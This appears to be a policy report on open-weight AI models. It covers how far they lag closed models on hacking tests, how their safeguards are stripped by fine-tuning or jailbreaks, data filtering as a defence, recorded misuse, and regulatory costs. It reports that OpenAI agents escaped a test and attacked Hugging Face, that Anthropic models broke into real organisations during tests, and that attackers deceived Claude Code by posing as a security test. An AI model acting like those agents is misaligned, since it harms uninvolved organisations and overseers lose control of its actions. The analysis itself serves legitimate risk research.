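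Epoch's definition of catching up is generous. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would lengthen the lag to six months. The average gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

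Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag between open and closed models may still be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, so the best public models can be less capable than the best that exist.

### Government tests of hacking ability

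A general index is a poor measure of any particular danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability directly in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

One test is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest are meant for people with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

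The other kind of test is a simulated computer network that the model has to attack on its own from a foothold inside it. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Attacking it involves 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test is therefore longer than the four to seven months in AISI's headline.

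AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model can also stall because it loses track of a long task, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The gap was wider, at six to ten months, for open models released between January and September 2025.

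CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates a model's ability based on which tasks it solves and how hard they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest lag for the same model. Yaroslavvb looks up when a closed model first reached an open model's score on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

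| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lag for this one model doubles between the top and bottom of the table, so a single figure such as "four months" means little unless the reader knows which test it comes from.

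### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two government institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small and weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access.

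A low success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts would give an attacker a just over 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 22 runs would cost roughly $1,000. But the one-in-ten rate comes from a single success in ten attempts, and the true rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas in a real company the first few failures might alert the security team.

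Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits, programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer. The institutes tested this with ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for the weakness.

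### When an open model should have matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. The company restricted access for that reason.

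Adding the lag of four to seven months that AISI found to April gives a window from August to November 2026. This prediction was uncertain because AISI had warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Anyone could therefore download it from about the end of August, near the beginning of the window.

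Anthropic then ran both models on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3, an open model, had caught up with Mythos Preview on this test in less than five months.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for reviews of open models, so its result needs support from elsewhere, and two other assessments provide some. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's September assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither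 finding shows that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview at building one kind of exploit, but not at hacking in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study that placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index of hacking ability. That lag puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the same lag, an open model as good as Mythos Preview across the board would be due in October or November, but no public test had shown one by the start of December.

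Progress in attacking simulated networks followed a different schedule. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulations and GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3's single success in July came about three months after Mythos Preview's announcement, before the window had opened. But Kimi K3 could not build the exploits that GLM-5.3 built a month later. Open models are catching up at different times on different skills, so a regulator who tracks only one benchmark could misjudge the date by months.

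### Whether similar scores mean similar ability

Open models come closest to closed ones on the easiest tests. The table shows some of the scores in CAISI's July report, as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 44 | 80 |
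| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39 | 32 (estimated) | 66 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21 | Not tested | 57 |

Mathematics and science questions no longer separate these models, because all of them answer nearly every question correctly. PortBench separates them well, and developers cannot train for it because CAISI keeps it private. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

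GLM-5.2 has also done better in companies' tests than in the government's. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models in tests that covered investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI also tested the harder task of turning a vulnerability into a working attack, and GLM-5.2 was well behind on that.

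Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found a similar gap between GLM-5.3 and leading closed models. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Leading closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12. Irregular tested them separately, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for a few missing scenarios to explain.

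Some of GLM-5.3's successes may also have come from memory. Irregular asked it to find flaws in open-source software, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. This matters for a benchmark such as CyberGym, which asks models to find known vulnerabilities, because a model that has seen the flaw or its fix during training has an easier task than one facing new software. Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

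Memory cannot explain everything these models can do. Kumari describes a session in which Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. The model combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Experts guided the work, so neither result shows what a beginner could do, but an expert criminal could do the same.

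These tests show that GLM-5.3 can do the kind of work a catastrophic cyberattack might involve, but none of them comes close to showing that it could cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Z.ai's revenue exempts it from having to assess how far that work could go, so California lacks the information it would need to determine whether its law has a loophole.

A closed model with GLM-5.3's abilities might also have avoided review under the American framework, even though the same abilities had caused alarm in April. The framework specifically targets hacking, so GLM-5.3 looks like a better candidate for a loophole there, but it covers only state-of-the-art models, and newer American models had moved ahead by the summer. They averaged 76 per cent on ExploitBench in the Kimi K3 study, according to The Decoder, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview in CAISI's earlier tests.

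### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, for example, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Other companies in Anthropic's restricted programme brought the total number of vulnerabilities found above 10,000, though some of these may not have been fixed.

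A fix only helps people who have installed it, and it can help attackers in the meantime. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can study a security fix before the update reaches users and work out what was wrong. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 such fixes. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 also produced one-click exploits this way, for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The studies used different set-ups, so their numbers are not comparable. A defender who used the lag to fix hundreds of bugs now has to deliver the updates much faster.

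Whether a few months are enough depends on the defender. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company's security team used GLM-5.2 for the investigation described earlier. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, calls Delangue's argument overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since Mozilla and a hospital have very different staff and equipment. The lag protects hospitals mainly by giving their software suppliers time to issue updates, and only if the hospitals install them.

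### Why the evidence on biology is thinner

AISI's study covers only hacking, and the institute says the results don't support conclusions about other abilities. Similar tests for biological weapons are much harder to run because most of the work of making a pathogen happens in a laboratory, whereas a model can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network without harming anyone.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. A fluent answer full of mistakes could score well, so the results don't establish whether GLM-5.2's answers would be useful.

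There is limited evidence about practical skill. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, answered long written biology questions well. But they fell far short of human experts at tasks such as debugging laboratory protocols, even after OpenAI trained a version to be as capable in biology as possible. Epoch estimates that the larger of the two took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below both California's threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those models are now more than a year old, and their results are weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can do.

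Adding four to seven months to the date of a closed model's biological breakthrough would therefore be little more than a guess at when an open model would match it. The lag could be shorter, because open models already score almost as well as closed ones on written science questions. It could also be much longer if practical laboratory work is more like the tasks in PortBench than like a written exam.

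## What open release does to safeguards, and the misuse on record

An open model can be more dangerous than a closed one that scores the same on a hacking test, because its developer gives up the controls that come with keeping the weights on its own servers.

### What a developer can no longer do

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer also cannot see how people use their copies or trace an attack back to a user. If the developer fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is admitting to problems that affect its own releases.

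The number of copies makes tracking harder still. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face built from one Chinese model family, Alibaba's Qwen. That count excludes copies that people have downloaded but not uploaded again.

Developers that also host their open models, as DeepSeek does, keep some control because they can block customers of their own service. Many customers can't easily run the largest open models themselves, because the hardware is expensive. But a blocked customer can move to another host or rent the hardware.

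Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. People who have the weights can undo this training, often cheaply and with little loss of ability. One person with the skill to do this can publish the altered model for everyone else to use. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that people had already tuned numerous open models to perform harmful tasks or ignore their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

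Some open models refuse little to begin with. In CAISI's 2025 tests, cited by the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Regulators therefore learn very little from an open model's refusal rate, and it is more useful to measure what the model can do once it stops refusing.

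### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical experts, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

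The researchers first trained a version that almost never refused. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and separately in hacking, on 264 practice challenges. Few attackers could match their training methods, which OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

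The extra training barely helped with hacking. None of the models completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the hardest set of hacking puzzles. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

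OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests provided an outside check. The researchers gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, which makes it look like a bigger advance over other open models than it was. But they had fairly little specialist data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model.

The hacking results went out of date in less than a year, when Kimi K3 completed a full attack on one of AISI's simulated networks. The method of testing a model after extra training is still useful. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts. Under a law that accepted tests of the model as released, the score on file would have been zero.

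Testing an altered version is expensive, and many of the developers that current laws exempt could not afford OpenAI's approach. A government institute could run the tests for them if it received the weights before publication. The results would also have to stay valid for years. When someone finds a better way to elicit a closed model's abilities, the company can test again and restrict access, but an open developer has to anticipate such improvements before release. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

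### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If people can undo refusals, a developer could instead try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers left the text unfiltered for some models and removed documents on subjects related to biological threats for the others.

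The filter had two stages. The first searched for suspicious terms and passed more than 90 per cent of documents without further checks. The second used a small AI model to read the rest and decide which to remove. Running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the first had flagged.

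The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target subjects but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens about those subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defences.

That is a large improvement, but from a low starting point. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who had got this far could easily continue. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, because the harmless stand-in data and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

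Filtering also fails if somebody gives the model the missing information. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second defence helped with this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. But an attacker who already has the right documents gains less from a model, because they could read the documents themselves.

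O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the text on a subject from training, while OpenAI only roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. That left plenty to learn from, and gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as a similar model without that change. The gpt-oss study therefore doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) builds on this work by filtering out medical text and also pushing the model away from medical knowledge at intervals during training. To make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Predicting such text well falls well short of giving useful help. Medicine was only a convenient test subject, and few customers would want a model with no medical knowledge.

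Deciding what to remove is a problem for any filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents loses good material. It explores removing individual tokens instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out, because much of the knowledge it requires is ordinary programming.

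A regulator who wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data would need to ask about the data before training. If a reviewer found that knowledge a week before release, the developer would have to filter the data and train the model again from the start. The EU, for example, could ask open developers to include a list of what they removed in the training-data summaries they already have to provide.

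### Marginal risk, then and now

In 2024 the main argument against restricting open models was that nobody had shown they added much danger. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). For each threat, they asked how serious it already was, how well existing defences worked, whether open models made it worse, and how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. They reviewed earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found that the research was not enough to establish how much risk open models added.

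In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones. It advised the government to keep monitoring the risks.

Marginal risk is worth assessing, but the result depends on which models a new release is compared with. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best open model available. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but ten releases raise the top score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

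SB 53 handles the comparison between a model's output and already available information better than many developers do. The law excludes information that is available elsewhere, but it does not count other AI models as a source, so a company cannot excuse what its model reveals because a rival's model reveals the same thing.

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Open models that match the best closed models would go through standard evaluations, and those "well below" them would need only lighter checks. They do not put a number on "well below", so Z.ai could argue for either category for GLM-5.3, which had caught up at building exploits but not at hacking in general.

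The 2024 finding no longer holds for hacking ability. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which has a hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. There is much less evidence that attackers have used such skills to do more damage. In biology, the most careful public test of an open model is still OpenAI's. It found little added risk, but it is weak evidence about the stronger models of 2026.

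### Recorded misuse of open models

Chinese hackers use open models, particularly DeepSeek's. *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, an August 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 as saying that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after handing routine tasks to AI. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from several groups but could not always tell which model they had used.

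The doubling is hard to interpret because attacks might have risen anyway, and the story gives no figures for groups that did not adopt AI. State hackers had also automated this kind of work long before. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor that ran a large scanning platform, built by human engineers, from 2018 until June 2026. Its clients included China's security ministry and army, and its hackers broke into American energy laboratories in 2024.

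Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a much more detailed record of a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had connected DeepSeek to a program that let it search for and attack targets by itself. In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek picked a software flaw, found that it could not exploit it on the available target, researched others and switched to a more promising product. Every attack it tried on its own failed because the targets lacked the settings the exploits needed.

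Working by hand with more conventional tools, the same hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the automated attacks failed only narrowly and that they saved hundreds of hours of target research. The claim that they failed narrowly is debatable, since the failures came from ordinary security settings that many other systems share.

This hacker sent his requests to DeepSeek's own servers rather than downloading the model's weights, so the company had the same chance to notice and block him as a closed developer would have had. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Keeping DeepSeek's weights private would not have fixed the weakness in this case, which was a poorly policed service.

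In the most serious case, somebody used up to eight AI agents to attack Taiwan's government for four days in early July 2026. Lee reports that the agents mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers built the tool from two open-source agent programs. This case is also the least clear, because neither Taiwan's digital ministry nor Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, identified the model behind it, which might have been open or closed.

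TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by late August, and its researchers thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Hackers seem to prefer a cheap, permissive model to a slightly better one. Tests can therefore show that a model is dangerous well before criminals find it worth using.

### Serious incidents with closed models

The best-documented serious incidents of 2026 involved closed models from the largest developers. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face in July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

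Nobody asked the models to attack those organisations. These incidents are failures of control inside a company, which is a different problem from a criminal misusing a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. But an open developer's agents could break out of a test in the same way, and a small developer might have fewer people watching them.

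Customers have misused closed models too. Anthropic says Chinese state-backed hackers used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations in September 2025, including technology companies and government agencies. NDTV also reports that a group broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code to move through its systems, after convincing the model that this was a security test. A Chinese start-up that sells hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

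These cases show that closed models can be dangerous too. They don't show that open models are safer, because nobody knows how much hackers use each kind. If hackers sent ten times as many requests to closed models as to open ones, equal numbers of incidents would mean that open models had ten times as many incidents per request.

### Whether the record is biased

People who worry about open models reply that misuse of downloaded weights is bound to be missing from the record. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their logs for attackers and publish what they find, but a developer has no such logs to search when someone runs its model on private hardware.

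The reply is partly right, but it combines two problems. The developer of a downloaded model has no logs of its use, while a company such as DeepSeek has logs from its own service and may say nothing about them. Lee complains that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models. The second problem applies to the hacker in Zhuhai, whom Unit 42 learned about only because his AI agent accidentally made his files public. A duty to report misuse could reveal more cases like his, but nothing about private copies.

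Without logs, the model used in an attack also goes unidentified more often than the attack itself goes unnoticed. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the attackers had used downloaded weights, Hugging Face would still have known about the attack, but it might never have learned which model carried it out. The attack on Taiwan's government looks like such a case, since it is on record but the model is unknown.

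The bias is therefore weaker for large cyberattacks, which victims often discover, than for quiet preparation. Somebody who asked a downloaded model for help with a pathogen and then gave up would leave no victim and no log, so a lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence that misuse isn't happening in biology than in hacking.

Better evidence would come from attackers' own machines, because investigators find those without help from AI companies. Unit 42's exposed server and the start-up's screenshots, which researchers found on a public shared drive, both showed hackers using hosted models. Two cases prove very little, because even if half of all hackers who use AI ran downloaded weights, there would be a one-in-four chance that two machines picked at random had none. Twenty such discoveries with no downloaded weights would be strong evidence that the practice was rare. TeamT5 could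 enlarge the sample by saying whether its logs show requests to DeepSeek's servers or to local copies.

Cloud companies also have useful records, because a criminal who can't afford the hardware for a large open model has to rent it or use a hosting service, and the host can look for signs of an attack. Researchers could also check what happens after OpenAI or Anthropic bans a hacking group. If the group carries on at the same pace, it has probably moved to a model the company can't monitor, whereas a slowdown would suggest that open models are a poorer substitute than critics fear.

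### Which duties would have prevented the harm

The table applies three possible duties to the recorded cases. The last column asks whether keeping the weights private would have stopped the attack.

| Incident | Model | Publish a safety plan | Test before release | Withhold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents, under test | No, OpenAI had one | No, the attack began in a test | No, already private |
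| Three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic's models, under test | No, Anthropic had one | No, the attacks began in tests | No, already private |
| About 30 organisations, September 2025 | Claude Code, hosted | No, Anthropic had one | No, Anthropic already did | No, already private |
| Zhuhai hacker, 2026 | DeepSeek, hosted by its developer | Unlikely | Only if it led to better checks on users | No |
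| Chinese state-affiliated groups, 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek, access unknown | Unlikely | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Publishing a safety plan did not prevent any of the incidents with closed models. Such plans may still have prevented other incidents, and they give regulators something to hold a company to afterwards. Publishing a plan is the central duty in SB 53, but this record gives little reason to think that extending that duty to DeepSeek would have stopped the hackers who used its models.

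Testing before release would have helped only if the developer had acted on the results. For a hosted model, that could mean checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious ones. Tests can also cause harm, as OpenAI and Anthropic discovered. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants the main federal bill to cover model containment. A duty to isolate models during tests would have addressed the Hugging Face attack more directly than any of the three duties in the table.

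Withholding the weights might have made a difference only to the state-affiliated groups, and even that is doubtful. They may have been using DeepSeek's hosted service, which doesn't require access to the weights. If they were running their own copies, withholding the weights would have helped only if DeepSeek had also refused them as customers, and a Chinese company might not have done so.

None of the recorded misuse of open models comes close to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. By that standard, the misuse does not show that DeepSeek's exemption is a loophole in California's law. Any argument for stopping a release must therefore rely on tests of what the model could do.

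## What the exemptions are for: cost, competition and research access

Tests, safety plans and audits cost money, and supporters of the exemptions say that small and open developers can least afford them. They also say the exemptions help challengers compete, keep AI cheap for other businesses and let researchers study the internal workings of models.

### Why the same duty costs a small firm more

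Much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed, so it hardly depends on how much a company sells. A lawyer needs about as long to read SB 53 for a small firm as for Google, but the small firm has to recover the cost from far fewer sales.

Few cost estimates have been published for the frontier laws, so the best-known figures come from a study that Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote for the European Commission in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They looked at high-risk products, such as hiring software, rather than frontier models. They estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. The table treats a euro as a dollar for simplicity.

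| Cost | Share of $5 million in revenue | Share of $5 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the system, low estimate | 3.9% | 0.004% |
| Setting up the system, high estimate | 6.6% | 0.007% |
| Maintaining it for a year | 1.4% | 0.001% |

The bigger company would probably pay more in practice, because it has more products and staff. But even if its set-up bill were 20 times the high estimate, it would be only 0.13 per cent of revenue.

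The estimates are contested. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticised the proposal, used them to argue that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Renda and his co-authors replied that many companies already had a quality management system and would only need to adapt it.

Revenue is also a misleading measure of a frontier developer's resources. The final training run for a model above California's threshold costs about $70 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, so a developer with $5 million in sales would need a great deal of other money to train one. The next table compares the high set-up estimate with the cost of the final training run.

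| Training compute | Approximate cost of the final run | Set-up cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | $70 million | 0.5% |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | $7 million | 5% |
| 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek's V4-Flash) | $1.75 million | 19% |

Cost is therefore a weak argument for SB 53's revenue exemption, because every developer it spares has already paid for an enormous training run. It is a much better argument against lowering the compute thresholds without also lightening the duties. (These percentages are only rough, because a frontier developer's duties differ from those of a company selling hiring software.)

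A much larger figure circulating in Washington comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. It estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. The estimate is therefore almost no help in working out what a developer would pay to comply.

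### Cheap duties and expensive ones

SB 53's basic model report costs very little to produce. Someone who knows the model could fill in its release date, languages and intended uses in a day or two. A risk framework takes more thought, although a small lab could adapt one that a larger company has published.

Outside audits cost more and recur every year. Illinois does not require them until 2028 and the FRONTIER Act has not passed, so there is no established price. Waiting for an audit could hurt a small developer more than the fee. If only a few firms are qualified and the wait is six months, a start-up with a year's money left would spend half of it before the audit began. A large company could avoid the wait by keeping an auditor on retainer. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office study the auditing market every year, but a queue might already have formed by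 the first study.

The cost of testing a model depends on how thorough the test is. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 in computing. According to a joint investigation by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), removing an open model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth. Most developers could afford the computing for a basic test of a model without its safeguards. Designing good tests requires scarce experts, but government institutes have already paid for much of that work.

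Rules can also favour large companies when smaller ones cannot read them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials had previewed it with selected companies but left out most smaller and open-source developers. Open developers are reportedly exempt, but a small closed developer may have to prepare for a review without seeing the framework that its larger rivals have read.

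### What happened to small firms under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the usual cautionary example of technology rules that apply to everyone. It covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Firms with fewer than 250 employees get only a narrow exemption from record-keeping.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside suppliers for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors. Use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent in the week after the GDPR took effect. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of that year, except in advertising,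 the category that regulators watched most closely.

Other studies found larger losses. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated in 2022 that companies serving EU markets lost about 8 per cent of their profits. Small technology firms lost nearly twice as much, and the largest had no significant loss.

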